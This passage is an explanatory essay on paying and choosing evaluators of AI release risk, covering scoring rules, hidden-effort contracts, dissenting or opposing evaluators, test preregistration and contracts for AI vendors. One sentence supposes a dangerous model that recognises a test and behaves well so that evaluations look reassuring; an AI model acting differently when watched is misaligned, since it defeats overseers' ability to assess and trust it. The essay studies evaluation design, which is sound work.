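Smaller lies cost the evaluator even less, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between its report and its real estimate. A one-point gap costs $10. If each point of reported risk costs the evaluator $200 in future business, its best choice is to report 10% when it believes 20%. It loses $1,000 in expected score payments and gains $2,000 in business. Doubling the stake would halve the gap to five points, but no finite stake would eliminate it.

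The logarithmic rule punishes confident errors more severely. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives a general version, which can be written as:

pay = base + scale × ln(probability given to what happened)

With a base of $100,000 and a scale of $50,000, small misreports near 50% cost the evaluator about as much as they would under the Brier rule with a $100,000 stake, but the two rules differ sharply further from 50%.

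| Report | Brier, flaw exists | Brier, no flaw | Logarithmic, flaw exists | Logarithmic, no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36,000 | $96,000 | $19,500 | $88,800 |
| 2% | $4,000 | $100,000 | −$95,600 | $99,000 |

An evaluator who believes the risk is 20% but reports 2% loses about $14,900 under the logarithmic rule, more than four times as much as under the Brier rule. The ratio is larger for small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes. An evaluator who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% loses $8 under the Brier rule and about $700 under the logarithmic rule.

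But an evaluator who honestly reports 2% would owe the developer $95,600 if the event happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that reporting zero for something that can happen gives an expected score of minus infinity. A contract could forbid reports below 1%, which would cap the debt at about $130,000, but many small evaluators still couldn't afford to sign it.

Even an evaluator with no reason to please anyone may not report its exact belief. If the cautious freelancer from the bounty example believed the probability was 20%, it would report about 25% under the Brier rule, because the higher report makes its income less uncertain. The developer can avoid this by using the score to set the evaluator's chance of winning a fixed prize. The freelancer then only wants the best chance of winning, which an honest report gives it.

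People may also treat small probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that such people misreport their beliefs under a proper scoring rule. Someone who treats a 2% chance as if it were 5% will report 5%. The payer can work out the true belief only after learning how that person weights probabilities.

An evaluator may think the risk is somewhere between 5% and 30% without having a single best estimate. If the developer always scores the midpoint, the evaluator earns the same by reporting 15% to 20%, so it has no reason to reveal how unsure it is. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes waiting until the evaluator has reported a range, then randomly choosing the rule that turns the range into a number for scoring.

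### Paying for the work behind the estimate

A scoring rule also rewards knowledge, because an evaluator who is closer to certainty expects a higher score. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* uses this property to describe conditions under which a decision-maker can get an expert to gather the amount of information that is best for the decision-maker.

In the worked example, a $100,000 stake is too small to make a full search worthwhile. An evaluator who puts the risk at 20% expects $84,000 without searching and about $91,100 with a full search. The extra $7,100 doesn't cover the $20,000 of effort, so the stake would have to be about $281,000. For an evaluator who puts the risk at 2%, and so expects to learn much less from searching, it would have to be about $2.06 million.

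*Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) studies how to pay an adviser when the payer can see neither how the adviser investigates nor what the adviser finds. The adviser may choose any investigation, and more informative ones cost more. The paper proves that the payer can still get the adviser to carry out whichever investigation the payer wants and report the findings honestly, by setting the right payment for each combination of report and outcome.

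If the adviser is risk-neutral and can afford losses, this costs the payer no more than it would if the payer could watch the work. For instance, the developer could set the stake at $281,250 and deduct $236,250 from every payment. The evaluator at 20% would then expect $20,000 if it searched, exactly the cost of its effort, and nothing if it didn't. But if it searched, found nothing, reported 11% and turned out to be wrong, it would owe about $177,000.

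The work costs more if the evaluator can never owe money. In the example, the cheapest contract pays $200,000 for a correct answer of "flaw", $50,000 for a correct answer of "no flaw" and nothing for a wrong answer. The $200,000 makes searching as attractive as saying "no flaw" without looking, and the $50,000 makes it as attractive as guessing "flaw". An evaluator who puts the chance of a flaw at 20% and searches expects to receive $60,000. With a bounty, the same evaluator needed only $20,000 on average, because it had to demonstrate the flaw and couldn't be paid for a guess.

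Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that both sides start with the same prior and that they eventually observe the truth and can make payment depend on it. The first assumption fails when the two sides disagree about risk. Under the $200,000 and $50,000 contract, an evaluator who sees a 2% chance of a flaw would skip the search, answer "no flaw" and expect $49,000, because searching would add only $2,000 to its expected pay. The developer can get an honest report of an evaluator's prior without knowing it in advance, but needs a rough idea of it to buy a search at a sensible price. A menu of contracts, like the one for bounties, could help the developer find out.

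*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) also assumes a shared prior and an outcome that both sides can contract on, but its forecaster decides repeatedly whether to keep investigating. The payment that best motivates the forecaster depends on the forecaster's current beliefs. For example, a forecaster who can earn a lot for correctly saying "safe" may stop early as searches that find nothing make a flaw look less likely. Raising the reward for later reports can backfire, because the forecaster can do nothing for a while and then lie about the findings.

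Li and Libgober prove that a contract asking for one final report gets as much work from an evaluator as any more complicated contract if the evidence settles the question, or if only one kind of evidence can turn up. The search in the worked example meets both conditions, since it either finds the flaw or finds nothing. Interim reports may help in a long project that could turn up inconclusive evidence in both directions. The reward in this model can be a public endorsement, so a developer or an outside body could also score evaluators that accept no fees, such as METR.

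### When a high estimate stops the release

A scoring rule compares an estimate with what happened, but a high estimate can prevent the developer from finding out. After the positive test, the evaluator believes the risk is 56%. If it reports this, the developer holds the model back and may never learn whether the flaw was real. If the contract pays nothing in that case, the evaluator earns nothing for an honest report, but can expect to earn $55,000 by falsely reporting 10%, because the developer would then release the model.

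Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem for a company that chooses between solar and wind power and scores only the forecast for the option it picks. In their example, an expert agrees with the existing forecast for wind but knows that the one for solar is too optimistic. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert falsely claims that wind can't be profitable, the company picks solar and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

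For a single release limit, the developer can remove this temptation by paying a flat $91,000 whenever it holds the model back, which is what an evaluator who puts the risk at exactly 10% expects to earn under the Brier rule. An evaluator who puts the risk lower expects more than that from an honest report, and one who puts it higher expects less than that from a false low report. Both therefore do best by reporting on the side of the limit that matches their own estimate.

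Because the payment is flat above the limit, estimates of 11% and 56% earn the same, and the evaluator has no reason to be accurate in that range. It may also have no reason to search. An evaluator who starts at 20% can collect $91,000 without doing any work, because even a full search that found nothing would only lower its estimate to 11%, which is still above the limit.

When a developer is choosing between several options, a scoring rule can also reward an expert for steering the developer towards the most predictable one. In Hudson's example, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The second is worse but easier to predict, so an honest forecast of it earns a higher expected logarithmic score (−0.56 instead of −0.69). The expert therefore gains by claiming that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, so that the developer chooses the second.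 Similarly, an evaluator comparing two safeguards could earn more by steering the developer towards one that is almost sure to fail.

One solution in this literature is to randomise the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that a market gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision-maker might take any of those options. The decision-maker divides the score by the probability of the option it took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the less likely ones count for more, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

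For AI releases, this remedy can be worse than the problem. A developer might have to release a model 5% of the time even when the evaluator rates the risk at 56%, and multiply the evaluator's score by 20 when it does, turning a $100,000 stake into $2 million. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a bad enough action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities they would use. He proposes scoring two or more experts against each other instead, so the result depends on what evidence they share.

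Randomising the investigation would be safer. The developer could hold the model back and, one time in ten, pay a second team to examine it thoroughly enough to settle whether the flaw exists. In those cases, it would multiply the evaluator's score by ten. This works only for flaws that an investigation can confirm or rule out, and the larger score again exposes the evaluator to losses it may not be able to afford.

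In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a payer that always follows the expert's recommendation. They find that every proper scoring rule for this case amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the payer's project. The shares give the expert a reason to recommend the best action and reveal how much value it expects, but the payer can't also give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the probability of a particular outcome. This is a serious limitation for a developer that wants a risk estimate. Shares in the developer's profits would also give the evaluator the developer's interest in a launch, including its reasons to overlook harms to other people.

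### Rare harms and nearer events

Even if the developer releases the model, the outcome provides little evidence about who was right when the harm is rare. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, the second evaluator earns only $10 more under the Brier rule. Even if 1% is the correct figure for every model, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent releases would cause no catastrophe.

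Developers can check estimates of more common flaws sooner. Suppose one evaluator gives each of ten models a 20% chance of being flawed, and another gives each a 2% chance. The first should expect all ten to be sound 11% of the time, and the second 82% of the time. Ten sound models in a row would therefore be evidence against the first evaluator's estimate, although a developer might need several years to release that many.

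An uneventful release doesn't prove that a model is sound either. Suppose a flaw, if present, has a 30% chance of coming to light within a year. An evaluator who thinks the flaw is 20% likely to exist should forecast a 6% chance that it will come to light in that time. The developer would be wrong to compare that 6% with its 10% limit, because the limit applies to the chance that the flaw exists. The contract has to state which event the evaluator is forecasting.

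In practice, the developer can score forecasts of nearer events that it will observe whether or not it releases the model. The evaluator could forecast what a second team will find next month, or how often a known attack will succeed in 1,000 new attempts. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" when the payer's only information about the truth comes from the adviser, but a second team's results can give the developer another source.

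Such a forecast reveals more when the event is more closely tied to the flaw. Before the inexpensive test in the worked example, the evaluator, who thinks the flaw is 20% likely, expects a positive result 9% of the time. The developer, who thinks it is 2% likely, expects one 5.4% of the time. An evaluator who believed 20% but gave the forecast that follows from 2% would lose only $130. If the event is instead a full search by a second team, the honest forecasts are 10% and 1%, and the same misreporting would lose the evaluator $810. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, both sides will forecast a reassuring result, and their forecasts won't show that they disagree.

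A developer could also make the evaluator's pay depend on what the developer later decides. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the examples of baseball scouts, who earn a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters, who are paid if their candidate passes the firm's own screening and gets the job. They warn that such contracts can distort the payer's decision. If a developer owed its evaluator a bonus for every model it held back, it could avoid paying the bonus by releasing the model.

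### Evaluators with a stake in the decision

A scoring rule makes honest reporting the most profitable choice only if the evaluator cares about nothing but the score. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost an evaluator $150,000 in expected future profit. To avoid that cost, an evaluator whose true estimate is 56% could report 10% and lose about $21,000 in expected score. Deterring that misreport would take a stake of about $720,000. An evaluator whose true estimate is 20% would lose only $1,000 by reporting 10%, so deterrence would take a stake of $15 million.

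Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An evaluator whose shares would lose $20,000 if the developer delayed a release is in a similar position. If the developer deducts $20,000 from the evaluator's pay whenever it releases the model, the evaluator gains nothing by influencing the decision and has only the score to maximize. Boutilier proves that any payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert must include this deduction.

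The developer has to know the size of the evaluator's stake in the decision. Boutilier shows that if the developer knows it only to within $10,000 and always deducts, say, the midpoint of the range, the evaluator can gain at most $10,000 by misreporting. If the Brier score is multiplied by $100,000 to set the payment, an evaluator could still profit from a report up to 32 percentage points from the truth. If it is multiplied by $1 million, the limit is ten points. Shareholdings are easy to value, but the developer can hardly know what a future job offer is worth to an evaluator. Boutilier also assumes that the outcome is visible whatever the decision, as the weather is, so his rule doesn't help when halting a release hides the outcome.

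Keeping the release limit secret makes it harder for an evaluator to steer the decision, but Boutilier notes that one who can guess roughly where the limit is will still be tempted to try. He adds that the temptation is greatest for estimates near the limit, where the decision-maker is almost indifferent between its options, so a wrong decision does it little harm. But when the public bears most of the harm, a wrong decision that barely affects the developer may matter a great deal to everyone else.

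Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget can rule out manipulation by experts who have a stake in the decision. For some beliefs, the decision will be wrong by at least:

(experts' outside interests ÷ payment budget) × sensitivity of the decision

Sensitivity measures how much the decision changes when the reports change. In one example, a city spends more on flood barriers as experts' average estimate of the risk rises. Doubling the payment budget halves the minimum distortion, and making spending twice as responsive to the estimates quadruples that minimum.

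If a developer sets a strict release limit at 10% risk, moving an estimate from 10% to 11% reverses the decision. The developer could reduce that sensitivity by widening access gradually, for example from no users at 15% risk to full release at 5%. Shading an estimate by one point would then change access by a tenth of full access, but the developer would have to accept some use of a model that a strict limit would have blocked.

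Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that rewards accuracy most where the decision is most sensitive to the estimate. In simulations based on data about loans in Uganda, it increased a lender's profits. A simple bet applies the same idea to a release limit of 10% risk. The evaluator says whether the risk is above or below the limit, and earns $90,000 for saying "above" if the flaw exists, or $10,000 for saying "below" if it doesn't. An evaluator that puts the risk at 20% loses $10,000 in expected pay by saying "below", ten times what it would lose under the Brier rule by reporting 10%. But the developer doesn't get an exact estimate, and still has to find out whether the flaw exists.

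Manipulation is easier to prevent when it takes the form of a bribe to the expert. A rational briber will pay no more than the decision is worth to them, so a large enough scoring budget can make bribery unprofitable. Wüthrich and colleagues find that the necessary budget grows in proportion to what the briber stands to gain. A developer that hints at future contracts is much like a briber, and if a launch is worth $50 million to it, the budget could be far larger than any ordinary evaluation fee. Appointing the evaluator for several years and barring other business with the developer would probably protect the estimate at much lower cost.

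## Choosing evaluators because they disagree

Disagreement can substitute for a bounty, because an evaluator that thinks the developer is about to make a mistake has a reason to search even if nobody pays it to. Suppose stopping the release of a flawed model is worth $200,000 to the evaluator in the worked example. That equals the smallest bounty that would make it search, so it will search unpaid. An evaluator that shared the developer's 2% estimate would search unpaid only if stopping the release were worth at least $2 million to it.

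*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models this motive. An adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing and would choose the same action if they knew the facts. They differ only in their priors, and each knows the other's. The adviser is no more skilled than anyone else. It decides how hard to investigate, which the decision-maker can't observe, and more effort makes it more likely to find informative evidence. It can then show the evidence or claim to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. Pay can't depend on effort or findings, so the model suits fixed-fee contracts like those the September open letter allows.

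### Persuasion and prejudice

In the model, the developer chooses a point on a scale, not between release and delay. Suppose it must decide how strict an AI system's safeguards should be. It expects the right setting to be 100, and the evaluator expects 120. Each thinks its own estimate could easily be off by 10 points (one standard deviation). A successful investigation gives a reading of the right setting that is just as imprecise, so each side moves halfway from its original estimate to the reading.

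Without evidence, the developer chooses 100. The evaluator expects a reading of about 120, which would move the developer to 110. The developer expects a reading of about 100 and no change. If the harm from a wrong setting grows with the square of the error, evidence that both sides see is worth this much to the evaluator:

gain = reduction in uncertainty + (gap before evidence)² − (gap after evidence)²

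| Gap before evidence | Reduction in uncertainty | Persuasion | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 20 | 50 | 300 | 350 |

An evaluator who agrees with the developer about risk gains from evidence only by learning more. An evaluator whose risk estimate starts 20 points from the developer's also expects the evidence to persuade the developer, which makes the evidence seven times as valuable to that evaluator.

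The other motive is to avoid what Che and Kartik call prejudice. When an evaluator known to favour strict safeguards says it found nothing, the developer suspects that it found something reassuring and kept quiet. If the developer thinks the evaluator had an even chance of finding evidence, it will choose about 98 instead of 100 when the evaluator reports nothing. The evaluator thinks 98 is even worse than 100, so its gain from having evidence to show rises from 350 to at least 430.

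Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a more general result in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own prior. In the worked example, the evaluator expects the inexpensive test to raise the developer's estimate from 2% to an average of only 2.3%, and a full search to raise it to an average of 10.9%, ignoring false demonstrations. The developer expects the same search to lower the evaluator's estimate from 20% to an average of 12%. Both therefore have a reason to want the full search, although they can't both be right about its result.

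### What the evaluator keeps back

A wider gap also leads the evaluator to withhold more results. In the safeguards example, a reading of 80 would lead the developer to choose 90, while the evaluator would want 100. If the evaluator stays silent, the developer chooses 98, so the evaluator withholds the reading. It will do the same for any reading between about 56 and 96. Below 56, the evidence is reassuring enough that even the evaluator would rather disclose it than have the developer choose 98.

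The developer expects 39% of readings to fall in the range that the evaluator would hide, but the evaluator expects only 5% to. An evaluator can therefore sincerely promise candour when it takes the job and still end up with a result it would rather not report.

If the evaluator's effort were fixed, the developer would do best with someone like-minded, who hides nothing. But disagreement increases effort, and Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is therefore better than none. When the difference is small, halving it cuts the evaluator's motive to persuade to a quarter, but cuts the loss from withheld results to about an eighth. A slight disagreement therefore helps more by increasing effort than it hurts by leading the evaluator to withhold results. The proof doesn't give the best size for the difference, which depends on how burdensome effort is for the evaluator and on the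 quality of the evidence.

A wide gap between the developer's and evaluator's views is safer when the evidence is conclusive, because people with different priors will agree once they have seen it. In the worked example, a reproduced demonstration of the flaw puts both sides' estimates above 90%, so the evaluator has no reason to hide it and the developer can't easily ignore it. A developer can therefore choose a red-teamer who disagrees with it sharply to look for flaws of this kind. An evaluator who interprets ambiguous records of a model's behaviour has more opportunity to withhold evidence, and needs either a more moderate view or a duty to report everything.

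Some of the model's assumptions fail in AI evaluation. The evaluator has to care what happens to the AI system, since an indifferent contractor gains nothing by being right. The developer has to be open to persuasion, and a developer with a fixed launch date may not be. The model also assumes hard evidence, and a report that relies on judgement is easier to slant.

The assumption that both sides want the same thing may be the least realistic. A developer earns money from a release while other people bear much of the risk, and many evaluators would tolerate less risk than the developer does. An evaluator who shares the developer's beliefs but always wants stricter safeguards doesn't expect evidence to move the developer toward them. If both sides will see the results, evidence is worth 50 to this evaluator, the same as to a like-minded one. If the evaluator sees the results first, it has a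 reason to withhold some. In a numerical example, Che and Kartik find that a small difference in preferences leaves the decision-maker worse off, and only a large one helps.

Differences in belief and preference can also offset each other. Suppose the evaluator expects the right setting to be 120 but accepts more risk than the developer, so it wants safeguards 10 points looser than the developer would if both knew the facts. After any reading, the two want the same setting, so the evaluator hides nothing. Evidence is still worth 150 to it, three times what it is worth to a like-minded evaluator. A developer could look for such evaluators among AI enthusiasts who think its models are riskier than the developer does.

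The theory has little empirical support. Che and Kartik report a simple regression in which US Supreme Court majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent. This fits the idea that people work harder when they have someone to persuade, but difficult cases could produce both more dissent and longer opinions.

### Why a veto can weaken the search

An evaluator who makes the final decision doesn't need to persuade anyone. In the safeguards example, an evaluator in charge would choose 120 without evidence and gain only 50 by investigating, compared with 350 when the developer decides. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that authority encourages people to gather information, because nobody can overrule how they use it. Che and Kartik find this effect too, but in their model complacency outweighs it. Aghion and Tirole assumed that both sides would make the same choice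 without information, which isn't true of people who disagree about risk.

The worked example shows the same problem with a release decision. An evaluator who puts the risk at 20% and can veto any model with a risk above 10% will block the model without searching, because even a search that found nothing would leave the evaluator's estimate above 10%.

A veto gives the developer a stronger motive to look for evidence, because it has to persuade the evaluator. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should keep its authority, but they judge the outcome by the decision-maker's beliefs. The public may prefer to make the developer prove its model safe. In that case, someone other than the evaluator with the veto should check the developer's evidence, because that evaluator has little reason to work hard.

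### Which dissenter to choose

Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare contrarians, whose preferences go against what the decision-maker would do without advice, with conformists, whose preferences support it. If the expert is fully informed or can easily learn fine detail, a conformist is better when the truth is probably near the middle of the range, and a contrarian is better when it is probably near one of two extremes (both results assume a symmetric distribution). If the expert can get only coarse information, a contrarian gathers more of it on average and is the better choice. A search that either finds a serious flaw or finds nothing is closer to the coarse-information case.

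Evans and Reiche also favour the contrarian when the decision-maker can verify the evidence, because a contrarian has less reason to hide results that go against its own side. The developer in the worked example, at 2%, will release the model if it hears nothing. An evaluator who wants the release can make it more likely by hiding an alarming result, but one who wants to stop it can't do that by hiding a reassuring result. A confident developer should therefore choose a worried evaluator, and a developer inclined to hold its model back should choose a confident one.

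Evaluators may also dislike being seen to disagree, especially with a client who might hire them again. Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026), in *Disliking to disagree*, model an adviser who wants the listener to think their opinions are close. This adviser discloses results that would leave the two sides near agreement and hides those that would reveal a large difference. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser instead discloses the extreme results.

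The listener still learns more from an adviser whose initial opinion is further from the listener's. If the adviser stays silent, the listener assumes that the original gap may remain, so an adviser gains more from disclosing something that narrows the gap when the gap is wide. But the advisers in this model prefer listeners who already agree with them. If evaluators choose their clients, developers will tend to get the like-minded evaluators that many would have picked anyway. Khalmetski and colleagues also find that the listener learns most from an adviser who is about as confident as the listener, so a developer with a tentative view may learn little from a dissenter who is certain.

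### Paid advocates on opposite sides

A developer can also give people opposing interests by paying them to argue for opposite conclusions. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for this when pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a developer plans a limited release. If it gets only evidence of danger, it will hold the model back. If it gets only evidence of safety, it will release the model widely. If it gets both or neither, it will keep to its plan. Searching for each kind of evidence takes $20,000 of effort and has a 30% chance of success.

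With two advocates, each has a 21% chance of winning, because its own search must succeed and the other's must fail. A prize of about $95,000 is enough to make both search, and the developer expects to pay $40,000 in total. A single investigator would earn a prize if the decision changed in either direction. But if it found both kinds of evidence, the plan would stand and it would earn nothing, so it would be tempted to do only one search or hide one of the results. Even if it hid nothing, the prize would have to be about $167,000 to make it do both searches, and the developer would expect to pay $70,000. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no prize would be large enough to make it do both.

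This saving depends on tying pay to the decision made, which the open letter rules out for embedded evaluators. If the developer can verify each piece of evidence and pay for it separately, a single investigator in this example also costs $40,000. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts based on the information provided. It finds that people who already favour a side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as opposing advocates. A developer could therefore pay fixed fees to two evaluators with opposite beliefs and rely on each one's wish to persuade as motivation.

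Whether the pair is better than one dissenter depends on how close the developer's risk estimate is to its release limit. If the estimate is 2%, the developer already intends to release the model, so an evaluator who thinks it is safe won't change the decision. A second evaluator is more useful when the estimate is near 10% and evidence in either direction could change the decision.

A second evaluator can also reduce the first one's effort. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* studies experts who gain in proportion to how far they move the decision-maker's belief, and finds that each investigates less when the others investigate more. A decision-maker may therefore do better with one biased expert than with several, even several with opposing biases. But Xu and Suen (2012) find in *Investment in Concealable Information* that a second source of independent information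 gives the first less reason to conceal what it has.

In two models that Kartik and colleagues analyse, one adviser's candour can make the other more candid when hiding or falsifying information is costly, but less candid when disclosing it is costly. In the second case, adding an adviser can leave the decision-maker worse off. A developer that makes evaluators go through weeks of confidentiality review for each finding could therefore learn less from two evaluators than from one.

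Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult one or both of two advisers. The first has views similar to the leader's but imprecise or overlapping information, while the second is more biased but has better or independent information. Making the second adviser more biased can lead the leader to dismiss the first. Two evaluators with opposite opinions may still rely on the same tests. If they do, together they provide less evidence than they appear to.

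### Registering tests and reporting every result

Withholding results becomes a serious problem when the developer is inclined to hold the model back and the evaluator agrees. Suppose the first test in the worked example had been stronger, with a likelihood ratio of 7. The developer would now put the chance that the model is flawed at 12.5%, above its limit, and the evaluator would put it at 64%. The evaluator then runs another test and gets a reassuring result, which the test gives for 80% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones. If the evaluator reports this, the developer's estimate falls to 6.7% and it releases the model. The evaluator's estimate is still 47%, so it thinks the release would be a serious mistake and has a sincere reason to withhold the result.

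An evaluator who stays silent about a reassuring result may not delay a release for long. Suppose the developer thinks there was an 80% chance that the evaluator ran the test, and knows that the evaluator would hide a reassuring result. Silence then lowers the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to about 8%, and the developer releases the model anyway. The developer would respond the same way if the evaluator had never run the test.

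Registering tests in advance removes the ambiguity. Before testing, the evaluator files a plan with a third party, stating which tests it will run, on which version of the model, how many times, how it will score them and when it will stop. The evaluator must report the result of every registered test, including those that failed or that it abandoned. The third party can compare the plan with the developer's usage logs, which would show any unregistered runs. A deadline for each result prevents the evaluator from holding back a reassuring result until after the decision.

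Red-teamers can't list every attack in advance, because they base each attempt on what they learned from earlier ones. But they can register the area they will search and the hours they will spend, and keep a complete log of their attempts. When they find a promising attack, they can register a new test and run it on fresh cases. The developer can then distinguish an attack that worked once in 500 attempts from one that worked in 40 of 50 planned trials.

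The stopping rule matters even when both sides see every result. *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019) studies a funder who decides how long public research continues while someone else acts on the results. If the two disagree only in their beliefs, a patient enough funder keeps the research going until it provides full information. An impatient funder may stop as soon as the other side's belief supports the action the funder wants. An evaluator who cares mainly about this month's release could likewise stop testing when the developer's belief reached 12.5%.

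The choice of tests also matters. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a sender who influences a decision by choosing an experiment whose result everyone sees. Under certain conditions, the sender can benefit for almost every pair of different priors, even where it would gain nothing if the priors were the same. The contract should therefore let the developer add tests to the registered plan but not remove any the evaluator chose.

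Registration reduces evaluators' incentive to investigate. Xu and Suen point out that someone who only wants to influence a decision has no reason to collect evidence if they must reveal all of it, because the evidence will, on average, leave the decision-maker's estimate unchanged. They find that more freedom to conceal evidence may even lead to more disclosure, because it encourages people to investigate.

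That argument is weaker for an evaluator with a different prior, who still expects a full search to move the developer towards the evaluator's view, even when everything must be reported. In the safeguards example, registration removes the fear of prejudice and lowers the evaluator's gain from at least 430 to 350, which is still seven times what a like-minded evaluator would gain. Registration therefore suits evaluators who believe that the developer is wrong. Someone who shares the developer's estimate but wants the model stopped would have much less reason to search, and the developer would need planted flaws or inspections to be sure that the search was done.

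### Reports the developer dismisses, and evaluators who refuse

A developer may discount bad news because it comes from a known pessimist. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluator is as likely to be careless as careful, and a careless one would get a positive result 15% of the time whether or not the model was flawed. The likelihood ratio of a positive test then falls from 5 to 2, and the developer's estimate rises from 2% to 4% instead of 9%. Che and Kartik note that an adviser who expects this treatment has less reason to investigate, and that the problem gets worse as the gap in opinion widens. They expect decision-makers to choose advisers closer to their own views when unsure of the advisers' competence.

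The developer can test an evaluator's competence separately, by planting flaws for the evaluator to find. Before a registered test is run, the developer can also commit in writing to a likelihood ratio for each possible result. If it first gave an alarming result a ratio of 5 and lowers it to 2 afterward, it has to explain what it has since learned about the test.

Some of the most worried people will refuse any contract, perhaps because they think their name would lend the developer credibility or because they won't accept its confidentiality terms. Che and Kartik consider advisers who can turn the job down. Those who disagree more tend to be less satisfied with the decisions that follow, so the developer may have to pay them more. But an adviser who expects the developer to hire someone closer to its own views instead has a reason to accept, because they think refusing would lead to a worse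 decision. The developer should still gain from choosing someone with a different opinion if it cares more than the advisers do about getting the decision right, or if they expect it to replace them with someone who shares its views.

This reasoning won't persuade someone who objects to working with the developer at all. The developer can still invite that person to propose a test publicly and state what result would change their mind. A contracted evaluator can then register the test, run it and report the result to both the critic and the developer.

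## AI systems as evaluators: what takes the place of pay

When the evaluator is an AI system, money can influence only the company that supplies it. Rewards during training can shape the system's behaviour, and terms in its instructions, such as the promise of a bonus, might too. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI* that money can align human workers with a goal, but that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives "is less clear and depends on training and fine-tuning".

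### Paying the vendor

Buying evaluations from an AI vendor raises the same hidden-effort problem as hiring human evaluators, except that the vendor can skimp on computing power instead of working hours. Vendors usually charge per token or by subscription, and neither price depends on quality. The vendor runs the model on its own computers, so it can secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model and keep the savings. The buyer will struggle to notice, because even the best model's answers vary.

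Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose paying the vendor according to a quality score. In the simplest case, the system either passes or fails a test and the vendor earns money only for a pass. The smallest payment that makes the better model worth supplying is:

payment for a pass = extra cost of the better model ÷ (better model's pass rate − cheaper model's pass rate)

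A vendor might be tested on a set of planted flaws and spend $1,000 more per evaluation to use the better of two models. If the better model passes 80% of the time and the cheaper one 30%, the payment for passing has to be $2,000 to make the better model worth using, and the buyer expects to pay $1,600. If the cheaper model passes 70% of the time, the payment rises to $10,000 and the expected cost to $8,000. The buyer should therefore look for a test that separates the two models, whether or not it is difficult. Saig and colleagues saw this in data on models that write code, where the contract for the easier set of programming problems cost more because the models' pass rates on it were closer together.

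The paper's main theorem extends this to many possible scores and several cheaper models. The contract with the lowest expected payment is the best statistical test for telling the desired model from the others, multiplied by a constant. The buyer needs to know how often each model earns each score, but only an upper limit on how much the vendor could save by switching models. In an experiment with three sizes of Llama 2, an older model family, this uncertainty about costs raised the expected payment by 15%. A version that minimised the largest possible payment gave nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for most answers and extra for the highest score.

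Scoring answers well can be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies two-stage inspection to real data on AI models. The same method can also check human evaluators' effort. In one case, the buyer wants the vendor to use GPT-4o instead of either of two cheaper models. The buyer first checks, for free, whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it further. The buyer sends short answers for a costlier comparison with a reference model's answer and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. If a winning answer is worth $2 to the buyer, the buyer's expected gain is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the closest contract without this second stage.

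Good first results sometimes warrant more testing than bad ones. In a software bug-fixing case, the buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, the buyer ran the extra tests after two passes if they were cheap, after two failures if they cost more, and never if they were very expensive. Saig and colleagues assume that the vendor chooses only which model to run. A real vendor that knew the rule about length could also tell a weak model to write short answers, so the first signal should be hard to fake, such as the result on a few planted flaws.

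Vendors also decide how long a model works on each problem. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that covers this choice and the choice of model together by giving the vendor a share of the value of the output. In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens and then levels off:

accuracy = ceiling × (1 − e^(−rate × tokens))

Some models also use a minimum number of tokens before their accuracy starts to rise. As the vendor's share grows, the vendor first uses more tokens on the cheaper, weaker model and then, at a certain share, switches to the stronger one. Sreenivas and Larson estimated these curves for two small Llama models on maths problems. The weaker model's accuracy levelled off at 50% and the stronger one's at 82%, and they set the stronger model's price per token at four times the weaker one's. With these figures, the vendor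 should switch at a share of about 37%.

Their estimates imply that the vendor would use about 700 tokens per problem just before the switch and about 590 just after it, while accuracy would rise from about 47% to 70%. A buyer who judged effort by token count would think the vendor had started making less effort. A simple learning algorithm, placed in the vendor's role without being given the formula, learned to switch at about 41%. A strong language model given the same choice in a prompt generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

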